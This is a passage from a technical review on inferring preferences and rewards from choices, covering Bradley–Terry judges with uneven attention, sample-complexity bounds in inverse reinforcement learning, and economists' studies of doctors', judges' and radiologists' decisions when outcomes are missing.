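Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The judge easily sees that B is better than C but has trouble with the other two comparisons. The table uses one of the settings where he confirms the reversal. The last column comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison.

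| Comparison | True difference Δ | Attention β | How often the judge picks the better response | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The judge favours the better response in every comparison, but the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B beats C so easily that its score rises above A's. More labels would only increase the learner's confidence that B is best.

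Scores can reproduce the choices exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Here the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no scores fit. But choices can pass this test and still produce the wrong scores. Suppose attention is even, but the judge leans towards concise responses by an amount that depends only on how concise each one is. The log odds then add up to zero around every loop, but the fitted scores combine her preference with her leaning.

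A more flexible model wouldn't solve this. Xing proves that if defaults are unrestricted, any rewards and any levels of attention can explain any set of choice probabilities, since we can always set η to whatever is left over. This is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann found, with the default in place of the planner. If we can assume that there are no defaults and that the judge always pays some attention, the majority in each comparison favours the better response. The three majorities then give us the correct order of A, B and C, which the Bradley–Terry fit gets wrong, but not the size of the differences.

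### The price of low attention

Even when a comparison does reveal which response is better, low attention makes it expensive. Suppose we know β, there is no default, and the difference in reward is either δ or −δ. (Here δ is the size of the difference, not the risk of failure.) Xing proves that to decide which it is with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least

3.24 / (β²δ²)

labels. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1 that is 324, and with β = 0.01 it is 32,400. The 1/β² arises as it did for the hesitant doctor, whose near coin flips also provided little evidence. A simple majority vote needs about three times as many labels as the bound, so the bound has the right order. When β is zero, the answers are coin flips and no number is enough.

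A similar limit applies even when the learner picks each comparison after seeing the earlier answers. Active learning methods often look for comparisons that split the judges, assuming these are the most informative, but they are the least informative ones available if the judges are split because they can't see the difference.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. He then measured how much of the variation in the log odds runs around loops, which no set of scores for the models can explain. The share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed a Bradley–Terry model exactly. About 0.8% of the simulations gave a share at least that large.

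This is decent evidence that no single list of scores explains the votes, but weak evidence about attention, because the votes come from many people with different questions, and pooling them can produce loops even if everyone pays full attention. The result also weakens (p = 0.06) when ties count as half a win for each side. The misfit is small, and ranking these models by their Bradley–Terry scores loses little of the information in the votes. However, the loop test could not detect a preference that voters share, such as one for confident answers.

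### Data that can separate preferences from mistakes

More choices of the same kind can't separate reward from attention, but other measurements might. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. People's sensitivity to it varied by a factor of six, which suggests that β differs greatly between judges. Their choices indicated which bar was closer but contained almost no information about the size of the difference. Response times contained some, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

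Response times might therefore help to explain an even split. If the judges all took a long time, the two responses may be close, and if they answered quickly, they may not have looked. But this is a guess based on a different task. Judging angles involves no hidden errors, whereas a judge who reads a long response slowly can still miss the mistake in it.

Another approach is to watch people pursue a goal that the observer already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), gave simulated people a known reward, used their choices to estimate the coefficient β of the Boltzmann model, and then used that estimate to learn an unknown reward. With 20 calibration choices, they learned the unknown reward nearly as well as if they had known the true β. Calibration helped even when the simulated people had systematic biases,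 such as ignoring long-term consequences, that the Boltzmann model does not describe.

If calibration isn't possible, Ghosal and colleagues recommend assuming a low β, which treats people as less reliable than they seem. When someone makes a mistake, the likelihood the robot assigns to the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. When someone makes no mistakes, the true reward remains a best-fitting one whatever β the robot assumes, so a low β does less harm. Jonnavittula and Losey also prefer a robot that remains unsure to one that becomes confident about the wrong reward.

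Calibration would also help an observer who doesn't know which rules a person considers. (This application is not from Ghosal and colleagues.) In the earlier example, two people decided identically although one had c = 0.4 and used feature 1, while the other had c = 0.6 and used feature 2. The observer could ask each of them to decide practice cases as if c were 0.65. The first would say yes to the half of group A that looks best on feature 1, and the second to the half that looks best on feature 2. They would disagree about a quarter of all cases, so 11 practice decisions would give the observer a better than 95% chance of finding out which feature a person uses. The observer could then estimate that person's own c from their ordinary decisions at the 1/m rate.

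The observer would still have to assume that the doctor uses the same evidence in practice cases as in real ones. But a doctor who never has time to look at the ECG in a crowded emergency department may well look at it during a quiet exercise.

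## Do the rates carry over to behaviour that unfolds over time?

In the decisions considered so far, what the doctor does with one patient has no effect on the next. In most behaviour, though, earlier actions affect later decisions. A doctor who orders a test today decides about treatment tomorrow knowing the result, and a driver who brakes late enters the next bend at a different speed. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from sequences of actions like these. It usually models them as a Markov decision process, in which the person's current state and action together determine her reward and the probabilities of the next state. She tries to maximise her total reward over the whole sequence, so she may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it lets her reach later, and the learner has to separate the two.

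### The doctor's problem as a special case

Laidlaw and Russell show that inverse decision theory is a very small problem of this kind. It has two states (the patient is having a heart attack or is not) and two actions (treat or send home). The reward is −c for a false positive, −(1 − c) for a false negative and 0 for a correct decision. Each step has a new random state that does not depend on the doctor's earlier actions. The problem is partially observable because the doctor sees only the patient's record, not the state.

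The standard way to handle a hidden state is to replace it with the person's belief about it, here the posterior probability q. As before, sending a patient home shows that c is at least q, and treating shows that c is at most q. Each level of belief adds another constraint on c because the same c applies at every level. If each belief had its own unrelated reward, as each state does in many Markov decision processes, a decision at one level would reveal nothing about the rewards at the others.

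Laidlaw and Russell believe their insights apply to partially observable problems in general and hope to extend the analysis to sequential decisions, but they do not prove that the rates carry over.

In a small enough problem they do, as this invented example shows. Suppose the doctor can also order a conclusive test and decide once she has the result. The test costs k, on the scale where the costs of the two errors sum to 1. She sends a patient home if (1 − c)q is below k, treats at once if c(1 − q) is below k, and otherwise tests. (This assumes that the test is cheap enough to be worth using.) Her behaviour therefore switches at two levels of risk:

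q₁ = k/(1 − c) and q₂ = 1 − k/c

An observer who finds both cutoffs, q₁ and q₂, can solve for c = q₁/(1 + q₁ − q₂). For example, when c = 0.2 and k = 0.04, the chooser tests everyone between q₁ = 5% and q₂ = 80%. The observer learns nothing from what the chooser does after the test, because the result is conclusive.

The observer can again locate each switching point between two patients. If risks are evenly spread, an error of w in each point can cause an error of 4w in c. He therefore needs 351 decisions to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 1,750 to estimate it to within 0.01. Without the test he would need 74 and 369 respectively. The extra unknown multiplies the number of decisions needed by almost five, but the error still shrinks like 1/m.

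### Many rewards for one behaviour

This works because the observer knows exactly how the test behaves and has to find only two numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows a separate reward for every combination of state and action. In that case, even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest case, a constant reward, under which every behaviour is optimal.

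A less obvious ambiguity arises when a person gains 5 points for entering a room and loses 5 for leaving it. If she starts and ends outside, these points cancel and cannot affect her choices. In general, a reward r makes an expert's behaviour optimal exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − (average V of the next state) − A(s, a)

where V can assign any number to each state, and A is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. (For simplicity, this leaves out discounting of later rewards, and V and A may change from one stage to the next.) The rewards of this form make up the feasible reward set. Many researchers now try to estimate the whole set instead of picking one reward from it.

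Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, establish how much data this takes when the expert is optimal. Their learner can ask about any state and action at any of H stages, and receives a randomly drawn next state and the expert's action. They measure the error between the true and estimated sets by the Hausdorff distance, which is at most ε if every reward in either set has a reward in the other that differs from it by at most ε everywhere. With S states and A actions, any method needs a number of queries of order

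H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

on some problem, and asking about every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. (If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, H² replaces H³.) So the error shrinks like 1/√m, and no method can do better.

The constants in the two bounds are far apart, however. With ten states, two actions, twelve stages, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 12,700 queries and the upper bound is about 3.6 billion.

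The square root comes from estimating the random transitions, not from the expert's preferences. In their main theorems, Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner already knows what the expert does in every state, so all the queries go into estimating the transitions. If the learner knew the transitions instead, and the expert always took the same action in the same state at each stage, one observation of the expert in each state at each stage would give the feasible set exactly. Laidlaw and Russell's observer is closer to this second learner, because he knows the distribution of cases from the start.

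The learner could narrow the feasible set by assuming more about the reward, but this can make the estimate unstable. Suppose one action leads to outcome X 50.1% of the time, another does so 50% of the time, and both otherwise lead to Y. If only outcomes carry reward, an expert who chooses the first action must like X at least as much as Y. A learner who estimates the 50.1% as 49.9% would conclude that she likes Y at least as much as X. Metelli and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the Hausdorff distance is at least 1 for any nonzero error in the transitions, however small. Inverse decision theory makes a similar assumption when it applies one c to every patient, but it avoids this problem by taking the probabilities as known.

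Results for other targets are not directly comparable. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a single reward that generates the expert's optimal behaviour, and need on the order of n² log(nk) samples for n states and k actions. For demonstrations that the learner cannot choose, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports an upper bound of order H⁴S²C*/ε² from earlier work on a closely related target. C* is large when the data cover the relevant behaviour poorly.

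### Adding experts who fall short

A company that wants to learn its best racing driver's goals usually also has data from test drivers and juniors. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, ask whether the weaker drivers' behaviour helps to infer those goals. They assume that one expert is optimal and that the learner knows, for each of the others, a limit ξ on how much less total reward she earns than the optimal one.

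The optimal expert shows which action is better, and a weaker expert who takes a different action limits how much better it can be. For example, suppose half of all patients have a 5% risk of a heart attack and half have a 40% risk. An optimal doctor treats only the second group, so c is between 0.05 and 0.40, and observing more patients of these two kinds cannot narrow that range. A second doctor treats everyone, and the observer knows that her average loss per patient exceeds the optimal doctor's by at most 0.05. This extra loss is (c − 0.05)/2, so c can be at most 0.15. The second doctor would not have narrowed the range if she had made the same decisions as the first, or if the limit on her extra loss had been very loose.

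For this smaller feasible set, Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound with two parts. One is the cost of learning from the optimal expert alone, which is of order

SA(log(1/δ) + S) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The other part also grows like 1/ε², and becomes large if a weaker expert acts at random and takes some actions only rarely. Querying all states and actions equally often matches the larger of the two, up to logarithmic factors, when ξ is no greater than the smallest probability with which a weaker expert plays any of her actions. The rate is again 1/√m, even though each query now returns an action from every expert.

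It is hard to see where the learner would get ξ, because it is an amount of the reward he is trying to find. He can get ξ from a lap time or a hospital's survival rate only if he already knows how the expert values lap time or survival.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not assume an optimal expert. The learner keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator's behaviour is within a known distance of optimal. Suppose patients' risks are evenly spread and two doctors share the same c. One treats patients with a risk of 20% or more, the other 40% or more, and each has an expected loss at most 0.01 above the minimum. The first doctor's decisions are consistent with any c from about 0.06 to 0.34, and the second's with any c from about 0.26 to 0.54, so c must lie between about 0.26 and 0.34. Watching the same two doctors for longer would not narrow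 this range, but adding a third doctor with a different threshold might.

### People who are still learning

A demonstrator may also choose imperfectly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. In the paper's model, the person is the learner and sees the reward of each action she takes. A predictor sees only her actions and keeps revising his estimate of her reward function.

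They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner. Her regret after T choices is the reward she has lost compared with always choosing the best action, and no-regret means that her average regret per choice goes to zero as T grows. The predictor can then find her preferred action by assuming it is the one she took last. If her regret is at most f(T) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these guesses loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. With S states, he remembers her last action in each one, and the bound becomes S + f(T).

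He cannot learn the rest of her preferences from this assumption alone. Someone who watches a thriller every night has no regret whether she likes only thrillers or likes all films equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of prediction, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to T, so the average error never shrinks.

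Their counterexample is a person who takes the best action from the start and never explores. People who explore reveal more. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) studies bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. It shows that an observer can recover the exact rewards in the limit for a natural class of low-regret demonstrators, because how often they return to an option that seems worse indicates how much worse it is. But with two options, the error can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the demonstrator's regret, so better learners reveal less about the options they reject. The regret of a good bandit algorithm grows only in proportion to log T, where T is the number of choices, so halving the error reached after 1,000 choices would take about a trillion choices.

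In the second model in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper, a learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values. The predictor estimates the rewards from the logarithms of how frequently she has taken each action. Suppose β = 1 and a viewer's reward for a thriller is 1 higher than for a comedy. If her first 100 choices are coin flips and she then picks thrillers 73% of the time, the predictor estimates the difference as about 0.89 after 1,000 choices and 0.99 after 10,000.

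If the total error in the chooser's own estimates grows like √T, the predictor's average error shrinks like 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. If the chooser's total error grows like T^0.8, the predictor's average error shrinks only like T^(−0.2), so cutting it to a tenth could take 100,000 times as many choices. This bound on the predictor's error is also inversely proportional to the probability of the chooser's rarest action. It is not known whether the bound is tight.

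With several states, the bound is on her action values and gives less weight to states she rarely visits. An action's value is its reward plus the best she can expect afterwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also fix the sum of the action values in each state, so the predictor learns only the differences in value between actions in the same state, which do not determine the reward. For a closely related kind of random behaviour, Cao and colleagues show that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the person act in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors.

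### Choosing between pieces of behaviour

A learner can show a person two short sequences of behaviour (partial trajectories) and ask which she prefers, instead of watching her act. Her answer may depend on what she thinks would happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In sequence A the robot moves one step to the left, and in sequence B it takes two steps another way. A person prefers A if she believes that the robot would reappear on the right after leaving on the left, and B if she believes that the left is a dead end.

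Both people want the same thing. A learner who assumes they judge only the steps shown can explain the second person's choice only with a reward she doesn't have. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a sequence by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus V(end), the further reward the person expects from its final state. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. If the first person expects one more step after A and two after B, she scores A at −2 and B at −4. If the second expects four more after A and two after B, she scores A at −5 and B at −4. The learner can fit one reward to both people and a separate V to each. Comparisons between sequences that end in the same square help to separate the reward from V, because V cancels.

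Their main theorem is that if a reward and a V together reproduce a person's preferences between all partial trajectories, that reward also represents her preferences about the whole future, even if her beliefs are wrong. The theorem assumes that in the future she imagines, the starting point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

This result concerns identification, not the number of comparisons the learner needs. However, the score is a weighted sum of how often each state-action pair occurs and indicators for the state where the sequence ends. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry model, the √(d/m) bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for single choices should therefore apply, with d = SA + S for one person and a further S for each additional person. That bound covers only errors in the score differences between the sequences people compare, so it would not establish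 how well the learner separates goals from beliefs.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) do count comparisons in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*. Their learner chooses pairs of complete H-step trajectories for the labeller to compare, and looks for a compatible reward, one that reproduces the labeller's preferences between every possible pair. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between sets of rewards, as Metelli and colleagues do.

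If the labeller never makes mistakes, the learner must at least work out how she ranks the SA combinations of state and action at each stage. A learner who fixes all the questions in advance needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons in the worst case. One who adapts to the answers needs on the order of HSA log₂(SA), as in sorting. With ten states, two actions and twelve stages, the first learner needs at least 2,280 comparisons, and the second needs at least 733, based on a count of the possible rankings. Both may need more, because the rankings at each stage may not predict her choice between trajectories that differ at several stages.

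Drago and colleagues prove that if the learner stops with even one necessary comparison missing, the error can be as large as the largest possible reward. The worst-case error therefore stays at its maximum until the last necessary answer and then falls to zero, whereas the doctor's error shrinks gradually. Even then, the learner has only the set of compatible rewards, because noiseless answers show how options rank but not how much they differ.

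Random answers do reveal size. If a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model could report her exact probability of choosing each trajectory, H(SA − 1) comparisons would be enough, which is 228 in the example. In practice the learner has to estimate each probability from repeated answers. Drago and colleagues give a method for which a number of answers of order

S⁴A⁴H log(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

is enough, up to logarithmic factors and provided that rewards are not too large. Here V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the best chain of comparisons, where p is the probability of either answer, so V is at most 1/4. The best chain compares each combination of state and action with the next one in order of reward. With every constant set to 1, the bound is at least 9 billion answers for the same example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It shows that the number grows polynomially, but they do not prove a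 matching lower bound, and the true requirement may be far smaller.

### A restricted class over time

The table lists what these papers prove. In it, m is the number of queries or answers, and T is the number of actions the predictor has seen.

| Chooser | Data | Quantity bounded | Rate or number | Matching lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert (Metelli and colleagues) | Transitions and actions on request | Error in the feasible set | 1/√m | Yes, up to logarithms |
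| Optimal expert and weaker ones (Poiani and colleagues) | The same, with actions from all experts | Error in a smaller feasible set | 1/√m | Yes, up to logarithms, if the gaps are small |
| No-regret learner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Actions as they come | Average reward lost by copying her | f(T)/T, plus a term of order 1/T | None given |
| No-regret learner (same) | Actions as they come | Average error in all rewards | Need not shrink | Impossibility result |
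| Boltzmann learner (same) | Actions as they come | Average error in rewards or action values | 1/√T at best, up to logarithms | Open |
| Person with possibly wrong beliefs (Marklund and Van Roy) | Choices between partial trajectories | None (identification only) | None | None |
| Noiseless labeller (Drago and colleagues) | Chosen comparisons | Exact compatible set | At least order HSA log(SA) | Lower bound only |
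| Bradley–Terry labeller (same) | Chosen comparisons | Error in the compatible set | 1/√m | Upper bound only |

Laidlaw and Russell's rate for an unknown class is also 1/√m, but only by coincidence. The square root in the sequential results comes from averaging random transitions or choices, while theirs comes from pairs of people who decide almost alike for different reasons.

None of the sequential results covers a person who picks the best policy from a restricted class that the observer does not know. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* is probably the nearest, because it allows every demonstrator to be systematically wrong. But it assumes a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses, whereas a restricted class specifies how she goes wrong. For a single doctor, this assumption is the nearly optimal model that Laidlaw and Russell rejected because it leaves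 c unidentifiable.

Their own proof does not extend directly to sequences of decisions. It relies on two rules that disagree in a fraction η of cases having expected losses within η of each other. Over an episode of H decisions, two policies that disagree in a fraction η of situations at each stage can act differently at some point in up to a fraction Hη of episodes, and may face different situations from then on. If each decision can add up to 1 to the loss, their expected losses can differ by as much as H²η, which is 144η for twelve decisions. The observer would then have to predict the person's behaviour far more accurately before he could infer anything about her preferences. The proof also assumes that each patient has a single switching point. In a sequence, a change in c can alter an early action and so change which situations the person meets later, and nobody appears to have worked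 out when there would still be a single switching point.

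## Can the assumptions be met with real decisions?

Laidlaw and Russell's theorems take five things as given:

- The observer knows the true probability q(x) that "yes" is correct, given everything the person sees.
- The cases are independent draws from one distribution.
- One value of c governs all the decisions.
- The person minimises her expected loss, at least among the rules she considers.
- Enough cases fall near her threshold.

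They concede that the first assumption rarely holds in practice. Economists who study doctors and judges face the same inference problem with real records and have had to find ways around it.

### Inferring losses from a written strategy

The first application of inverse decision theory avoided most of these difficulties because it didn't require observing doctors. Swartz and colleagues inferred bounds on the relative costs from the accepted strategy for cervical screening.

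Such a problem can give only bounds on c. Two yes-or-no test results allow at most four levels of risk, so c can lie anywhere between two neighbouring levels, as it did for the doctor who checked only two signs.

*Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, the follow-up by Davies, Cox and colleagues, drew its probabilities from unusually good data. The data included each subject's true disease state, Pap smear result and colposcopy result (from an examination of the cervix under magnification). The researchers could therefore tell who had the disease, even among people whom the strategy would leave untreated. Hospital and court records seldom allow this.

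### What the doctor sees and the record leaves out

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors had to decide whether to test each patient for a blocked coronary artery, and did so in 2.9% of visits. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 16,405 characteristics of each patient to predict whether a test would lead to treatment.

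The model's predictions were reasonable for patients whom doctors had tested, but not for untested patients. In the held-out data, 266 tests were positive. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced another 2,738 positives, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider implausible. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as the ECG. When the researchers added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

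An invented example shows how this misleads an observer. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but the doctor also sees an ECG that the record omits. It is abnormal in 200 patients, whose risk of a blockage is 40%, and normal in the other 800, whose risk is 5%. With c = 0.2, she tests the 200 and finds 80 blockages. The observer has no results for the other 800. If he assumes they would have tested positive as often, he concludes that she sent home 800 patients at 40% risk, so her c must be above 0.40.

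This is the missing-outcome problem. The observer sees the correct answer only after one of the two decisions, and the decision-maker had reasons for choosing it. Without further assumptions, the observer knows only that between none and all of the 800 had a blockage, so the whole group's average risk could be anywhere from 8% to 88%.

Laidlaw and Russell's restricted classes do not help here, because they cover a doctor who uses less information than the observer has, and this doctor uses more.

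### How an error in q becomes an error in c

In an example constructed for this report, patients' risks are evenly spread and the observer overestimates every risk near the threshold by 5 percentage points. A doctor with c = 0.2 starts treating at a true risk of 20%, which the observer records as 25%. The observer's estimate of c therefore converges to 0.25, at the usual 1/m rate.

| Decisions observed | Where the estimate falls, with 95% confidence | How much worse she seems to think a missed heart attack is |
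|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 2.3 to 4 times |
| 369 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 2.8 to 3.2 times |
| 3,689 | 0.249 to 0.251 | 3 times |

The true figure is 4 times, which the observer's range still barely includes after 74 decisions but excludes after 369. The same error distorts the estimate more when c is small. A doctor with c = 0.05 would appear to have c = 0.10, so the observer would think she minds a missed heart attack 9 times as much as a needless treatment, when she actually minds it 19 times as much.

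Laidlaw and Russell point out that statisticians have many methods for estimating probabilities from samples. But the error in those estimates usually shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of known outcomes. To estimate a risk of around 20% in a group of patients to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the observer needs about 6,100 outcomes from that group. Once he knows q, he needs only 369 decisions to find c to the same precision. A good statistical model can also use data from other patients, but the error still shrinks at the slower rate. So unless outcomes are far more plentiful than decisions, estimating q is harder than finding c, and the 1/m rate applies only to finding c.

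### Using lenient colleagues to fill the gap

Suppose a second doctor at the same hospital tests more readily, and chance decides which of them sees a patient. Out of 1,000 patients with the same record, the second doctor tests 900 and finds 115 blockages. At most 100 more patients could have one, because only 100 were not tested, so the risk for this kind of patient is between 11.5% and 21.5%. The first doctor's 1,000 patients should have about the same number of blockages, and she found 80. So between 35 and 135 of the 800 she sent home had one, or 4.4% to 16.9%.

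The observer can now bound the first doctor's c without knowing what she saw in the ECGs. If she tests everyone whose risk she judges to be at least c, and her judgments are correct, then the average risk is at least c among the patients she tests and at most c among those she does not. Her c is therefore between 0.044 and 0.40. This is the same process of elimination as before, applied to group averages instead of single patients. More patients would make the estimates of these two limits more precise, but would not make the limits converge.

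Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, turned this reasoning into a test for judges who decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. The outcome is whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, and it is visible only if the judge releases him. If "yes" means detaining him, c is the cost of detaining someone who would have appeared. A judge who predicts accurately must have a c that is

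- no lower than the failure rate in any group of defendants she releases, and
- no higher than the highest possible failure rate in any group she detains.

For example, if 45% of the defendants she releases from one group fail to appear, and at most 30% of those she detains from another group would have failed to appear, no c satisfies both conditions. She could have had fewer failures to appear by releasing some of the second group instead of some of the first.

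The test works only if the groups being compared differ in risk but not in how much the judge minds detaining them. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's preferences, her decisions are essentially always consistent with accurate predictions. The same is true if the missing outcomes could take any value. This is the non-identifiability problem again. He therefore assumes that only a few characteristics, such as race and age, may affect preferences directly. As before, the decisions cannot confirm this assumption.

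*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013 (243,118 cases in total). Courts assigned judges to cases almost at random within a given courtroom and shift, so the most lenient fifth of judges could be used to bound the missing outcomes. Even in the full sample of 569,265 cases, dividing defendants by every recorded characteristic would have left an average of 4.24 cases per cell, so the researchers instead sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk.

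At least 20% of the 25 judges failed the test, under several assumptions about which characteristics could affect their preferences. These judges treated defendants at low and high predicted risk too similarly. But a judge could also fail because of a preference that the data do not capture. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances that make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to detain him.

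### Cautious radiologists and unskilled ones

When two people decide differently about similar cases, an observer who assumes they are equally skilled will attribute the whole difference to their preferences. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) shows how wrong this can be, using 4.66 million chest X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists in American veterans' hospitals. Whoever was on call read the next X-ray, so radiologists at the same hospital saw similar patients. Here the outcome is missing for patients diagnosed with pneumonia, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether he had it. The study counted a case as missed if an undiagnosed patient came back within ten days and was diagnosed with pneumonia.

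Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in c, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer, since each extra diagnosis either catches a real case or is a false alarm. Some radiologists must therefore be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Chan and colleagues measured the two differences separately by fitting a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and chooses a cut-off that suits her preferences and skill. The average radiologist regarded a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to c = 0.13. The ratio was 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 7.91 at the 90th, so c fell only from about 0.15 to 0.11. Skill varied widely and explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

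A radiologist who reads X-rays poorly is right to diagnose more patients than a skilled one would, because misses are so much worse than false alarms. An observer who ignored skill would conclude that she was unusually afraid of missing a case, even though her c might be the same as everyone else's.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the signals are distributed. For instance, the model's estimate of the share of patients with pneumonia is 5.1%, while the data alone narrow it only to between 1.5% and 7.3%. The finding that skill varies does not depend on those assumptions.

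### Does the doctor know her own limits?

The radiologists studied by Chan and colleagues resemble Laidlaw and Russell's restricted doctor. They have poor information, but they know it is poor and choose the best cut-off for it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a kind of error that fits the assumptions less well.

They looked for two mistakes that doctors could not both make if they predicted risk accurately and tested everyone above a single threshold. Doctors who tested too much because they were paid per test or feared a lawsuit would test some low-risk patients but would not leave out high-risk ones. The hospital's doctors did both. At $150,000 per year of life saved, 62% of the tests were not worth their cost. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk fifth (defined by the risks of tested patients). Of the untested patients in the highest-risk tenth, 15.6% had a serious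 cardiac event or died within 30 days, while clinical guidelines call for considering a test at 2%.

Many of these patients had not had an ECG, which doctors give to anyone they suspect of a heart problem. This suggests that the doctors missed the danger, rather than recognizing it and judging the patients too frail for treatment. Testing also seems to have helped. Among high-risk patients, those who happened to arrive during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least.

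Part of the explanation fits the restricted-class model well. Among statistical models ranging from simple to complex, the one that best predicted risk used 224 variables, and the one that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49. Doctors gave most of those 49 roughly the right weight. An observer could reasonably treat the doctors as choosing among rules based on a few dozen features.

However, the doctors also gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer model them as unaware of their errors. Such errors can bias the estimate of c. Suppose a doctor with c = 0.2 believes that patients with a certain kind of chest pain have a 20% risk, and tests them. Given the features she uses, their actual risk is 10%. An observer who knows which features she uses calculates an induced posterior of 10% and concludes that her c is at most 0.10, which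 would mean she minds a missed heart attack at least 9 times as much as a needless test. The real figure is 4. The observer's estimate is wrong because the theorem requires her to choose the best rule in her class, and she chose the rule that would be best if her beliefs were true.

A doctor might correct such a belief through experience, but she too may never hear what happened to the patients she sent home. People also may not minimise expected loss at all. In prospect theory, for example, they give small probabilities too much weight. Laidlaw and Russell mention this possibility but leave its consequences for inverse decision theory to later work.

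### Independence, stability and close calls

The remaining assumptions look easier to meet, or at least to check. The proof for a known class uses independence only to show that some patients will probably fall just above and just below the threshold. Repeat visits weaken this argument. The 246,265 visits to the hospital Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied came from 129,859 patients. If each patient's risk never changed, the observer should count patients instead of visits, which would leave about half as many useful cases. But the number of tests in the preceding hours did not affect whether the next patient was tested, so a busy laboratory did not make one decision depend on another.

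A single c is more plausible for one person than for a whole hospital. On a Monday evening, a patient in the highest-risk group had a 19.9% chance of being tested by the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance with those that tested least. This difference need not reflect different preferences, since triage nurses may notice and pass on different symptoms. But an observer who pooled the shifts would estimate a threshold that no actual doctor has.

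Preferences and circumstances also change over time. Rambachan and Ludwig warn that their results may not apply after 2019, when New York changed the conditions under which judges could set bail. An observer who could see q would have enough data to look for such changes, because each of the 25 judges heard at least 5,000 cases in five years, or about 1,000 a year. If the risks were evenly spread, 1,000 cases would locate c to within 0.004 each year.

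Risks are seldom evenly spread, though. Chan and colleagues estimate that about a third of the X-rays came from patients with practically no chance of pneumonia, many of whom had the X-ray for another reason, such as a broken rib. In the heart study, the highest-risk tenth of the scale contained only 0.15% of untested patients. If one of the bands beside a doctor's threshold contained that small a share of patients, the theorem would require about 2,500 visits, or four months at twenty a day.

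### Comparing c between groups

Laidlaw and Russell propose using inverse decision theory to test whether a decision maker treats groups unequally. The observer splits the decisions by a characteristic, such as whether the patient has insurance, and compares the estimates of c for each group. A doctor with c = 0.2 for insured patients and c = 0.4 for uninsured ones would let the uninsured patients reach twice the risk before treating them.

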